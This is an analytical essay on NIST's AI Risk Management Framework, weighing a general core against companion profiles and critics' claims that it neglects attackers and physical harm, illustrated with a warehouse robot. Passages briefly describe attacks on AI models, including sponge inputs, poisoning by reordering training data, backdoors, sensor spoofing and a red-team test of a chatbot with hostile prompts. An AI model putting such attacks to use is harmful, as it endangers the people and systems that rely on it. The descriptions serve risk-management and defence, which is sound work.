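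A general core also suits an organisation that uses several kinds of AI. A hospital might have X-ray software, a chatbot that books appointments and a robot that delivers linen. With a single core, one committee can approve all three, keep them in one inventory and use the same procedure when something goes wrong. NIST's *Appendix D* lists being "universally applicable to any AI technology" among the attributes that the framework should have.

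Another reason is that lists of attacks go out of date quickly. Almost four years passed between version 1.0 and the draft of its successor. Version 1.0 names some attacks but not prompt injection, which has since become a major concern for systems built on language models. A detailed list in the core would have had the same problem on a larger scale. NIST instead keeps its list in a separate taxonomy, and the November 2026 draft has a new index just for attacks on agentic systems.

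This is a good reason to keep the list out of the core, but the core could still include an outcome such as "the organisation has tested the system against a current public list of attacks". That outcome would apply equally to a bank and a robot maker, and it would not go out of date when the list changed. NIST could add it to MEASURE 2.7 without making the framework less general.

Defenders also point out that detailed rules already exist for computer security and for machinery. If NIST set a stopping distance for robots that differed from the one in a machinery standard, a manufacturer would have to work out which to follow. The concept paper therefore proposed that the framework "take advantage of and foster greater awareness of existing standards". The framework was also meant to work under any country's laws.

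NIST's Cybersecurity Framework shows how a general core can connect to detailed rules. Like the AI RMF, it lists outcomes in short statements. An *informative reference* links an outcome to a passage in another document that helps to achieve it. For example, an outcome about access to a system can link to detailed controls on passwords. NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) announced a guide to finding and using these links, with two worked examples.

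Profiles make a similar connection for a whole technology. NIST's *Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies* (2026) announced a draft for mobile networks with radio equipment from different makers. The draft explains how components that meet security specifications from the O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry group, support the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. Radio engineers can thus write the technical rules, and an agency's security manager can see where they fit in the agency's wider plans.

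The approach is harder to apply to AI because some of the detailed rules do not yet fit. The executive summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes AI risks as "in many ways unique", partly because changes in training data can affect a system in ways that are hard to understand. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents, including attacks, misuse and malfunctions, with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes updating the agency's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. NIST has published detailed cybersecurity guidance for decades, but the rules still have to be adapted to AI.

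The remaining argument for a general framework is that it gives specialists a shared vocabulary. A safety engineer may use "failure" to mean a broken sensor, while a security specialist may use it to mean a working sensor that somebody has fooled. If both describe the result as a risk with a likelihood and a magnitude, a director can at least compare the two and see that one likelihood is missing. NIST's concept paper called for terms, definitions and metrics that are relevant across sectors. NIST also publishes *crosswalks*, which match the outcomes in its framework to the clauses of another document. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could use one to see which of its existing records it can also use for the AI RMF.

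The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, has a framework for examining how banks use AI in lending, payments and fraud detection. OCC (2026) includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers, the kind of scale the warehouse team had to invent. This supports the view that a specialised body can supply what the core leaves out. But the OCC arranged its framework under six pillars and 16 components instead of NIST's four functions, so a bank that uses both has to match one structure to the other.

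The name change from AI to SI is a smaller obstacle to a shared vocabulary. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department is leaving legal language and historical records unchanged, so anyone searching for US government guidance will need to try both terms for some time.

### The Roadmap

NIST planned from the start to add to the framework. The executive summary of version 1.0 promised a Roadmap for further research and guidance, and NIST lists ten top priorities in it. Several of them would have helped the warehouse team:

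- **Risk tolerance.** NIST planned to help organisations find methods for setting reasonable tolerances. The team had no such method when it chose a limit of one collision in 20 years.
- **Testing.** NIST planned to develop tools, benchmarks, testbeds and standard methods for evaluating AI systems with the wider community.
- **Profiles.** NIST encouraged organisations and individuals to write them, alone or together.
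- **Case studies.** These would record how an organisation used the framework, what problems it met, how long the work took and what resources it needed.

The other priorities are crosswalks to international standards, trade-offs between the characteristics of trustworthy AI, teams of humans and AI systems, explainability, educational material, and measuring the framework's effectiveness. None of the ten mentions attacks, security or machinery. Work on profiles and testing could cover all three, but NIST's example subjects for profiles, such as criminal justice and lending, include none of them.

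The Roadmap has no deadlines. NIST can do the work with others, or other organisations can do it independently, and NIST's involvement depends partly on its resources. A research group with a good idea therefore does not have to wait for NIST. But nobody is responsible for a profile that no group chooses to write, and one for warehouse robots could easily go unwritten.

### How a profile is built

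In slides for a NIST workshop, Pascoe (2022) called current and target profiles *temporal profiles*. A *use-case profile* covers a particular application and takes account of the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources.

The distributor could use temporal profiles for its security tests. Its current profile would record one week of red-teaming before deployment, and its target profile might add two days after every update to the camera model. The company could then put the extra testing in its action plan. NIST notes that comparing the two profiles also helps an organisation estimate the staff and money it will need.

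A use-case profile takes more work because its writers have to choose a setting, decide which subcategories matter most there, and turn each broad outcome into actions that people there can carry out. *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises writers to include examples of how particular people would use the profile and to explain why they chose them. An example may be worth including because it is common, or because it is rare but could cause large-scale harm. For mobile robots, a robot carrying crates in a busy aisle would be a common case, and a robot moving explosives would be a rare one.

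The profile by Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, is a specialised companion for general-purpose AI. It is meant to "complement the broadly applicable guidance" in the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 23894. It keeps NIST's numbering, so a developer can read the general outcome and then turn to the same number in the profile. The table gives four examples.

| General outcome in the AI RMF | What Barrett and colleagues recommend to developers |
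|---|---|
| Everyone knows who is responsible for which risks (GOVERN 2.1) | Take on the tasks for which you have much better information or capability than other companies in the supply chain |
| The organisation understands the system's purpose, setting and possible effects (MAP 1.1) | Identify foreseeable misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological weapons |
| The organisation estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact (MAP 5.1) | Check whether the same error could occur in many high-stakes uses at once |
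| The organisation considers how to track risks that it cannot yet measure well (MEASURE 3.2) | Track important risks, such as vulnerability to data poisoning, even without a measurement |

The recommendation under GOVERN 2.1 would have helped in the warehouse. The software company has the training photographs and the test results, and the distributor has neither. If a robot profile contained the same principle, the software company would be the natural one to test the model on kneeling people, and the distributor could cite the profile when negotiating the contract. The software company could still refuse, because profiles are as voluntary as the core.

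Besides red-teaming, the profile's minimum expectations include tracking the risk of attacks under MEASURE 3.2. They do not include MEASURE 2.7, the subcategory on security, so a developer could meet them without following all of the profile's security advice. The profile's guidance for MEASURE 2.7 covers protecting *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. It also covers *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular signal sets off, and warns that it may be impossible to remove them.

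A profile also needs testing and maintenance. Barrett and colleagues tested their guidance retrospectively on foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. They published the results separately, along with a short guide for new users and a document that maps the profile to other standards and to laws such as the EU AI Act. A company that wrote a profile only for itself could skip most of this, but other companies would have to repeat its work.

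### What the argument depends on

A general framework is enough only if the specialised companions exist, stay current and work together in practice. The evidence needed to settle each point is fairly easy to specify, but much of it is missing.

One could test whether the companions exist by taking a real system, listing everything its users cannot find in the core, and looking for a finished document that answers each item. In the warehouse example, the team would need to fill all seven rows of the table with usable answers, such as a number of trials or a reliability figure for the stop button. A document that, like the core, tells the team to choose suitable metrics would not count.

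By this measure, coverage was still thin in 2026. More than three years after the AI RMF came out, NIST's main page for the framework listed only one finished profile, which Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote for generative AI and NIST published in July 2024. The page also had an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Other bodies have produced companions too, such as the Berkeley profile and the OCC's framework, so NIST's page understates what is available. Still, companions seem more likely to appear where a regulator or a well-staffed research group takes an interest, which may not happen for a distributor with one robot.

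It is easier to measure whether the companions are current, by comparing the date of each document's last revision with the date of the latest important change in the technology, the known attacks or the core itself. The Berkeley profile does fairly well. Its first version appeared in 2023, the same year as the AI RMF, and version 1.1 followed in January 2025 with actions from NIST's generative AI profile, which was then six months old. However, Barrett and colleagues left agentic systems for a future version.

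NIST has sometimes taken much longer to align its own documents. It updated the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024. NIST (2026) finalised a revision of its Privacy Framework to make the two easier to use together 34 months later, on 8 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1* reports that a document mapping one to the other is still to come. In October 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft revision of its handbook on information security for senior managers, which dates from 2006. Neither document is specifically about AI, but these delays suggest that NIST does not automatically update its other guidance whenever a framework changes.

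The problem grows with the number of documents. Suppose the distributor relies on five companions, each up to date 80% of the time. If their revisions are independent, all five will be up to date only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. A company can manage this if it knows which ones are out of date, so publishers could help by putting a review date on every companion.

Whether organisations use the documents together is the hardest point to establish. Records of a finding under one document changing a decision under another would be better evidence than downloads or citations, which would show little. In the warehouse, the security specialists found a pattern that hid its wearer from the camera. The documents worked together if the safety engineer heard about this and chose a scanner that did not depend on the camera. The robot would still be dangerous if the engineer never read the security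 report, even though each document could have worked as intended.

An experiment could test this. Researchers could plant ten weaknesses in a robot and give it to two groups of similar teams. One group would use only the core, and the other would also use the companions. The researchers would then count how many weaknesses each team found and fixed. If teams with the companions found eight and the others found five, but both fixed only four, the companions would have added paperwork without making the robot safer.

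NIST's Roadmap does include plans to study how well the framework works, by working with experts in programme evaluation to collect and share users' experience. NIST also has a web page with examples of how organisations use the AI RMF. These examples can show that a combination is possible, but organisations with good results are probably more willing to share them. NIST's report on the incident workshop discusses gaps in preparedness and response, and lists clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work. The findings are participants' views and do not measure how often coordination fails, but they suggest that a shared vocabulary has not settled who should do what.

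Guidance on combining the documents is also recent. The draft handbook of October 2026 includes an overview of how NIST's main frameworks relate to each other. NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity follows the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework, so users of the AI RMF have to match those outcomes to the AI RMF's own.

NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a more ambitious draft, which brings cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, operational technology and AI into one view of a company's risks. Executives could then compare these risks by their effect on the company's finances, mission and reputation. This would help the distributor's director, who otherwise gets separate reports on accidents and attacks. But a broken leg would appear in this comparison only as compensation, lost working days and bad publicity. Under the AI RMF, the harm to the injured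 person also counts, so the company would need to record that separately.

### The revision of the core

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, but did not ask it to add detail on attacks or physical systems. The plan did lead to other work on attacks, since NIST cites it as the reason for its report on AI incidents.

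Changes to the core can also make companions out of date. The Berkeley profile has a section on GOVERN 3, the category on workforce diversity, and gives large-scale manipulation through misinformation as an example of harm to society. Barrett and colleagues can keep both because the Action Plan does not bind them. But if a future version of the core dropped a category or changed the numbering, users of any profile that follows version 1.0 would need a crosswalk between the old and new numbering.

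The draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which NIST released on 9 December 2026, is out for public comment.

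## The case that the frameworks say too little about attackers

Many security specialists think that attackers affect every step of risk management, from the first description of a system to its retirement, so a core framework that barely mentions them will lead its users to plan mainly for accidents. Defenders of a general framework would instead leave attacks to companion documents, just as they leave stopping distances to machinery standards.

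### Why an attacker is different from a fault

NIST received this objection before it finished the framework. In 2022, Adversa AI's co-founder and chief technology officer, Eugene Neelou, argued in *Adversa AI expert feedback for the NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft* that "security is unlike other listed AI risks" because someone is trying to cause the harm.

In the warehouse, staff clothing might trigger a particular weakness in the camera model by chance once in 1,000 encounters, but an attacker who discovers the weakness can exploit it every time.

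Neelou wanted three changes to the framework. One was a separate subcategory in the first category of Map for *threat modelling*, which means working out who might attack a system, what they want and how they could do it. The draft's items dealt mostly with what the system was for and what might go wrong unintentionally. In the warehouse, the team considered two attackers because two managers happened to think of them. A threat model would cover staff, visitors, suppliers and outside criminals in turn, and list which parts of the robot each could reach. It might well have included someone at the software company, who could tamper with the camera model before it reached the warehouse. No company can defend against every attack, so a threat model also helps it decide which ones to prepare for.

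Another change would have tied the security tests in MEASURE 2.7 to this threat model, so that they covered every relevant way to alter a system's behaviour, infect it or extract information from it. Finally, Neelou thought the framework should have a separate security lifecycle based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which then had five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For the patterned vest, the distributor would identify the camera as a target, protect people with the scanner, use the robot's log to detect misses, respond by withdrawing the robot, and recover by having the model retrained. The distributor would then repeat the cycle, because the attacker may have a new vest.

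Version 1.0 came out five months after the second draft, with neither a subcategory for threat modelling nor a security lifecycle.

The security researcher Adelin Travers, in *Comments on the 2nd draft of the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, was more positive and called the core and the Playbook "excellent starting points". But Travers thought the draft gave bias too much space relative to the other characteristics, and that security was "not as present as it should be". The draft concentrated on attacks on data and models and overlooked the underlying hardware and software. A *sponge example*, for instance, is an input that makes a model use as much time and energy as possible. If one worked on the robot, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time would add 15 centimetres to its stopping distance. Travers also mentioned attacks that poison a model by changing only the order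 in which it sees its training data. Checking the training photographs would not reveal such an attack, because every photograph is genuine.

Travers also noticed that the draft's list of people who design, develop and deploy AI included data scientists and "socio-cultural analysts" but no technical security experts. This may be a more serious omission than any missing attack, because a security expert can find a current list of attacks for a team that may not otherwise know it needs one.

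NIST may have taken some of this advice. Travers proposed that the description of security cover responding to attacks in progress and recovering from them, and version 1.0 mentions both, although other commenters may have made the same suggestion.

### Starting from the threat

Researchers at IAPS, the think tank that later asked NIST for clearer red-teaming guidance, attributed the problem to how the framework is organised. Their paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), describes three ways to organise risk management for the most advanced AI models. A *functional* approach, such as the AI RMF, lists the activities an organisation should carry out. A *lifecycle* approach assigns safety work to each stage of development and use. A *threat-based* approach starts from attackers' methods and looks for a defence against each.

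With a functional approach, it can be hard to tell which threats the activities cover. With a list of attacks, the warehouse team might have thought to shine a torch into the robot's lens. But a threat-based approach deals only with attackers, so it would never have led the team to test the robot on a kneeling worker.

Ee and colleagues therefore recommend combining the approaches. They compare this to the layers of protection in a nuclear weapon. In 1961 a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb did not help, and only a simple low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. A company that looks for risks in only one way is similarly exposed to any risks that method misses.

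Ee and colleagues still advise developers to begin with the AI RMF, because it was the most detailed option available. They also wanted a catalogue of specific controls, like the roughly 1,000 that NIST publishes for ordinary cybersecurity, and a larger version of MITRE ATLAS, the public matrix of threats to AI systems. A defender of the general framework could accept both additions. The remaining disagreement is about whether the core should include an instruction to consult a list of threats, or whether users should be left to discover that one exists.

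A more recent paper, *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), repeats the complaint. It describes the AI RMF as "intentionally non-prescriptive" and adds a threat-modelling method to it. The method adapts STRIDE, an existing list of six kinds of threat used by software engineers, by finding an AI equivalent for each. For example, tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and denial of service becomes the exhaustion of computing resources.

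Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a chatbot in a test environment, using 50 hostile prompts, each run three times. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they added two safeguards. The safeguards therefore helped against those kinds of prompt, but the test doesn't show that threat modelling finds more weaknesses than the AI RMF does, because no comparison team used the AI RMF alone. They acknowledge that a single test on one model is a narrow basis, and they don't report giving an attacker the chance to adapt to the safeguards.

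*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, still lists creating AI security standards as future work. Such a standard has to establish which components need protection, what threats they face, and how much protection is enough. MEASURE 2.7 leaves all of this to the user, which is why the warehouse team could not judge its red-team results.

Schulman (2026), in *The Key Components of a Comprehensive AI Security Standard*, calls the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 a start but complains of "fragmented guidance". ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is less critical of general standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. It argues that because AI is software, these standards can reduce some of its risks if organisations also get specific guidance on applying them to AI. MITRE has tried to supply such guidance in SAFE-AI, which uses ATLAS to choose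 and assess controls under NIST's security standards.

### The Guelph audit

Most of these criticisms are matters of judgement. Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to put numbers on them. The team, at the University of Guelph in Canada, recruited five researchers to read three documents line by line:

- NIST's AI RMF 1.0, or more precisely its Playbook, which the results tables name as the text they scored;
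- the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), published in the EU in 2020;
- the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

The readers looked for "security concerns", meaning any recommendation or policy that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They worked separately, then compared their findings and dropped any they could not agree on. They gave each remaining concern a root cause, a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4.

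Four experts with experience of compliance programmes checked a sample of the concerns, chosen partly at random but weighted towards the most serious. A concern passed if at least three experts accepted it. The experts spent an average of about 65 minutes each.

The audit produced 136 concerns: 78 for NIST, 28 for ALTAI and 30 for the ICO toolkit. The readers attributed 32 of NIST's 78 to under-defined processes, 20 to ambiguous wording, 16 to weak protection of data and 10 to controls that nobody could enforce as written. One ambiguous phrase was "acceptable limits", which was undefined and which the warehouse team also had trouble with.

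Multiplying a concern's probability by its severity gives its risk score, which can be at most 20. Madhavan and colleagues built four metrics from these scores and ratings:

- **Risk Severity Index (RSI)** = the sum of all risk scores ÷ the number of concerns.
- **Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS)** = the sum of the risk scores for one root cause ÷ the sum of all risk scores.
- **Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI)** = each root cause's share of the concerns × its RCVS, added up over all root causes.
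- **Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP)** = the number of concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ the number of concerns × 100.

| Framework | Concerns | RSI | Average RCVS | AVPI | CSGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF Playbook | 78 | 10.54 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 80.00% |

### What the percentages count

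Madhavan and colleagues write in their summary that NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks", which is 54 of the 78 concerns. ALTAI's 75% is 21 of 28, and the ICO toolkit's 80% is 24 of 30.

"Fails to address" is misleading because the formula counts a concern as "unaddressed" if it is rated high or extremely high. The method has no step for checking whether another passage of the framework deals with the problem. More accurately, the readers considered 69% of the problems they found in NIST's text to be serious. The measured gap can also grow when the framework improves. If NIST fixed the 24 less serious concerns but not the other 54, its gap would grow from 69% to 100%.

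The paper's own ratings do not quite match these percentages. For NIST, it reports 19 extremely high concerns and 30 high ones, which makes 49 of 78, or 62.8%. The same calculation gives 60.7% for ALTAI and 63.3% for the ICO toolkit. Madhavan and colleagues probably used two slightly different rules. A concern that is "likely" and of "moderate" severity counts as high in the percentage formula but as medium in the matrix behind the ratings. Five such concerns for NIST, four for ALTAI and five for the ICO toolkit would account for the whole difference. By the ratings, the three frameworks are less than three percentage points apart, so the ranking means very little.

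Elsewhere in the paper, NIST's gap is 56.41%, which would be 44 of 78, with no explanation for the change. The July 2025 revision of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* still contains both figures and a table that swaps the results for NIST and ALTAI. Cyber Science Lab's summary of the paper gives only the 69.23% figure.

Two of the other metrics provide little information about security. The root cause scores for any framework add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of root causes, not on what the readers found. It is 0.25 with four causes and 0.33 with three.

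Despite its name, the AVPI measures how far a framework's concerns cluster under a few root causes, and it contains no information about attacks. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same cause. A framework with a single concern would get the worst possible score, 1, and look less safe than one with 1,000 equally risky concerns spread evenly over four causes, which would get 0.25.

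The RSI is easier to interpret because it is the average risk score the readers gave. The three averages lie between 9 and 11 on a scale that goes up to 20, so they do little to distinguish the frameworks.

### Whether the audit was fair to NIST

Madhavan and colleagues defined what counts as a concern, but they recruited readers from outside their group, with between eight and 27 years of experience. The definition is broad, since almost any general recommendation could weaken security if somebody carried it out badly. Longer documents also have more recommendations to criticise. The Playbook suggests actions for every subcategory, which may help to explain why it has the most concerns.

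Line-by-line reading can also miss topics that a framework leaves out. It can catch a vague sentence about monitoring, but not the absence of prompt injection from NIST's framework. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for missed concerns, so 78 could be too low as well as too high.

The readers agreed well on whether a passage contained a concern. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.88 for NIST, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI. The paper reports no such score for the ratings of probability and severity, on which the 69.23% depends. The readers settled their differences over those ratings by discussion.

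A larger problem is the treatment of details that NIST delegated. The survey asked the experts whether their organisation would be vulnerable if it followed the standard strictly "without additional measures". NIST never recommended doing so. The 2022 draft, in a passage that Travers quotes, described the framework as "not intended to be used in isolation", and version 1.0 refers readers to other NIST documents for security questions. The audit could count a deliberate omission, such as the level of risk tolerance, against the framework as if it were an oversight.

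The experts rejected nine of the concerns about NIST's text because AI and cybersecurity specialists could handle them adequately without further instructions. A company with good specialists might dismiss many of the remaining concerns for the same reason, but the car-parts distributor, which had to hire two specialists for a week, could dismiss very few.

Madhavan and colleagues audited each framework without its companion documents, and they list this among the study's limitations. They also assumed that organisations would implement every recommendation flawlessly, which favours the frameworks, since real organisations will often do less. A fairer audit would check whether companion documents, including NIST's own taxonomy of attacks, resolve each of the 54 serious concerns. If they resolved 40, the remaining 14 would be 18% of the original 78.

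The evidence on attacks against AI itself is thin. Madhavan and colleagues illustrate the dangers in NIST's text with the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, a 2017 software bug that leaked data from Cloudflare's network, and the theft of records from the health insurer Anthem. The first two were not attacks, and the thieves in the third exploited poor data protection, not a weakness in an AI model.

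The audit better supports Madhavan and colleagues' more modest claim that organisations are wrong to use the frameworks as security guides and assume that compliance brings protection. They do not think the frameworks fail at their original purpose. The paper does not measure how common it is to treat them as security guides, but the 78 concerns are good evidence that doing so would be a mistake. A security manager with only NIST's text would have to guess how often to monitor a system, what counts as an acceptable result and when to withdraw a supplier's product.

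### Critics with products to sell

Some of the critics would profit if organisations took their advice. Adversa AI offered NIST its own list of vulnerabilities, and its own security lifecycle as a model. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz work at universities, but they support their case with figures from HiddenLayer, which sells AI security. Their comparison table gives a limitation for every framework except their own, although they discuss their framework's limitations in the text.

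The clearest example comes from Cisco, which sells networking and security products. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) write in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that the AI RMF lacks the "granular, threat-enumerative detail" that security staff need for their daily work. They compare Cisco's new framework with four alternatives on seven dimensions, such as supply chains and systems with several AI agents. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven. MITRE ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy and the lists of common risks from OWASP, a non-profit security group, get one "Yes" each, and the guidelines of large AI companies get none.

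Chang and colleagues chose the dimensions and awarded the marks themselves, and they give no rule for separating "Yes" from "Partial". Some marks are hard to reconcile with their own text. NIST's taxonomy gets its only "Yes" for covering the whole lifecycle, yet they write in an appendix that it puts less emphasis on lifecycle management. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" for systems with several agents, although a dedicated taxonomy of threats to agents was still to come. The table omits the AI RMF, so it can't show how that framework compares with Cisco's.

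A commercial interest does not make the criticism wrong. IAPS and the Guelph team reached similar conclusions without promoting a product, and anyone can check that only one of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories mentions security. The commercial interest is a better reason to be cautious about the proposed remedies, since a company is likely to recommend more security tests if it sells them, or its own list of threats if it has one.

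A long list may also be of little use to a particular buyer. Cisco's list has 112 detailed attack variants, most of them relevant to language models, software agents and their supply chains. Only one is under "Cyber-Physical / Sensor Attacks", the heading closest to the warehouse robot.

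## The case that the frameworks say too little about physical effects

Critics who work on robots and infrastructure think the general frameworks were written mainly with AI that produces information in mind. Somebody can check a credit score before acting on it, but a robot or a pump controller acts on its own output, which leaves people less time to prevent harm and fewer ways to repair it. This criticism concerns accidents as much as attacks.

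*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of *embodied AI*, which senses, decides and acts through a physical body such as a robot, drone or driverless car. Its motion can make an error worse before anyone corrects it. If a person detector misses someone, the mistake is harmless in a program that sorts photographs but dangerous in a robot that relies on the detector to brake.

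### Less time to intervene

Suppose the warehouse gives a supervisor a live video feed and a remote stop button. If the supervisor takes two seconds to notice a person and press the button, the robot travels 3 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.75 metres before it stops. The robot's own system can stop it in a total of only 1.2 metres. A bank may have days to find and correct a wrongly rejected loan application, so human oversight that works well at the bank could be useless in the warehouse.

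Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call this the "speed-oversight gap". Their paper, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and reviews AI in critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. They argue that operators should measure the whole time from the start of an incident until it is contained, including the time spent checking the alarm, understanding it, getting approval, acting, and confirming that the action worked. AI security research more often measures the detector's accuracy or speed.

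Suppose an AI system at a waterworks runs a pump too fast, and a tank will overflow in 300 seconds. The alarm sounds after 10 seconds, the operator takes 60 to check it and another 120 to reach a manager who can approve closing a valve, and the valve takes 90 to close. The whole response takes 280 seconds, leaving 20 to spare. Letting the operator close the valve without approval would save 120 seconds, while a detector twice as fast would save five.

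### Actions that nobody can undo

The distributor can't reverse a broken leg the way a bank can reopen a loan application. Feng and colleagues therefore distinguish robustness, which means resisting failure, from *recoverability*, which means detecting a fault, isolating it and compensating for it while the system is running. They suggest measuring recoverability by deliberately introducing faults and recording how often, and how quickly, the system's fallback works.

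The warehouse team ran one such test when it unplugged the camera. By the rule of three, about 60 trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the fallback fails at most once in 20 trials. These trials are far more practical than the 300,000 encounters needed to check the person detector, because the team can unplug a camera whenever it likes.

For risky or irreversible actions, Thapa and colleagues recommend *bounded deployment*, which limits what an AI system may do, what it can connect to and how much damage it can cause. A waterworks might let the system adjust pump speeds within a set range but require an engineer's approval before it drains a reservoir.

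Digital harm can also be irreversible, however. Nobody can recall a leaked medical record, whereas a robot that takes a crate to the wrong table can bring it back. The critics therefore have a better case for asking whether people can undo an action than for treating every physical action as a special case.

### Sensors that drift or mislead

An attacker can send false laser signals to a *lidar*, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so that a vehicle fails to detect an obstacle. False GPS signals can make the vehicle miscalculate its position. Feng and colleagues point out that an accidental reflection can cause the same error as an attacker's laser. A test that covers only accidents or only attacks may therefore miss some causes of the same failure.

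Sensors also degrade without an attacker. Suppose the robot's scanner triggers the brakes when it measures an object 1.4 metres ahead, which leaves a margin of 20 centimetres over the stopping distance. If the scanner overestimates distance by a further 2 centimetres each month, the margin disappears after ten months. The scanner still detects every object, so its log looks normal.

*Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (Stewart, Moss and colleagues, 2024) applies the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI to five types of sensor. The simplest type only measures something, as a digital thermometer does. The most self-contained type, a *TinyML* sensor, runs a small AI model on its own chip and may send out only an answer, such as whether somebody is standing in front of it. Of the other three types, one sends data over the internet, one uses an AI model in the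 cloud, and one shares the processing with a nearby device.

The table compares their findings for two of the five types.

| Characteristic | Sensor that uses a model in the cloud | TinyML sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The model is hard to validate, though test data help | The compressed model is less capable, and staff often can't recalibrate the sensor remotely |
| Safe | An unpredictable model makes the whole system hard to validate | There is little room for safeguards, but less danger from a slow or lost connection |
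| Secure and resilient | Attackers can use the network, poison data or craft misleading inputs | Remote attackers have few ways in, but strong protection is difficult |
| Accountable and transparent | Several companies share responsibility | Accountability is easier, but transparency remains a problem |
| Explainable and interpretable | The model is opaque | The device has few resources for analysing its decisions |
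| Privacy-enhanced | Raw data often go to the cloud | Raw data stay on the device |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The model can add bias, so it needs varied data and extensive tests | Bias is hard to find or correct after deployment |

The isolation of TinyML sensors helps keep raw data private but makes the sensors harder to monitor. Their validity, explainability and fairness are therefore particularly hard to assess. A user of the AI RMF could improve privacy while losing the evidence needed to check the other three characteristics.

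Stewart and colleagues also list five kinds of risk that they think the framework does not fully capture:

- large amounts of poor-quality data;
- surveillance by sensors that people do not notice;
- the power to influence people's behaviour;
- electronic waste and energy use;
- changes in people's attitudes, including a feeling of being watched.

None of these is about injury. The study is good evidence that a general framework can overlook the properties of hardware, but weak evidence that it overlooks bodily harm. It is also a conceptual analysis, not an experiment. The researchers rated the sensors by their own judgement, came up with the additional risks at a workshop, and describe some of them as speculative.

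### Harmless words and dangerous movements

Many robots now use language models to interpret instructions and plan movements. Developers usually make language models safer by training them to refuse harmful requests, but an instruction with no harmful words can still produce a dangerous movement. For example, "Take the shortest route to table four" is dangerous if that route crosses a wet floor.

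Feng and colleagues propose "action-feasibility alignment", which means checking a planned action against physical limits as well as checking the meaning of the instruction. One tool for this is a *control barrier function*. It assigns each situation a number that is zero or positive if the situation is safe, and the controller rejects commands that would make the number negative. A simplified version for the warehouse robot is:

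*h* = *d* − 0.3*v* − *v*²/3

*d* is the distance in metres to the nearest place where a person could appear, and *v* is the robot's speed in m/s. The last two terms are the distances it travels while reacting and while braking on a dry floor. At 1.5 m/s, with a person one metre ahead, *h* is −0.2, so the robot is going too fast. To keep *h* positive, it would have to stay below about 1.34 m/s, or about 1 m/s on the wet floor, where braking takes twice the distance.

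Feng and colleagues suggest the share of time that a system meets such conditions as one measure of controllability. The warehouse team could record this number under MEASURE 2.6. But the calculation relies on a distance sensor, so a scanner whose readings drift can make an unsafe speed look safe.

To trace how one problem leads to another, the survey sorts embodied AI into four layers:

- **Physical interaction:** sensors, motors, power supply and basic communication.
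- **System and middleware:** the operating system, drivers and software that passes messages between components.
- **Algorithm and decision:** the models and programs that interpret sensor data, plan and control movement.
- **Cloud–edge and data:** remote updates, training data and services shared by many machines.

A faulty update from the cloud could slow the robot's person detector, delay the message to the brakes and cause a collision. If separate teams tested the update, the detector and the brakes, each might find its own part acceptable. Feng and colleagues argue that separate assessments of cybersecurity and functional safety, the discipline of making safety functions work reliably, can miss such interactions. They also say that industry concentrates on accuracy and cost and often adds security as an afterthought. These criticisms concern engineering practice in general, so they support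 the case against the AI RMF only indirectly.

### When switching off is dangerous

A drone that loses power falls, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. Even a manoeuvre meant to be safe can injure someone. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise driverless car dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over.

Infrastructure operators must also keep the service running. If a waterworks disconnects an AI system that controls its pumps, something else has to control them. Leaving the pumps at their last setting may make a tank overflow, and stopping them may leave homes without water. The safer choice could depend on the time of day, since people use less water at night.

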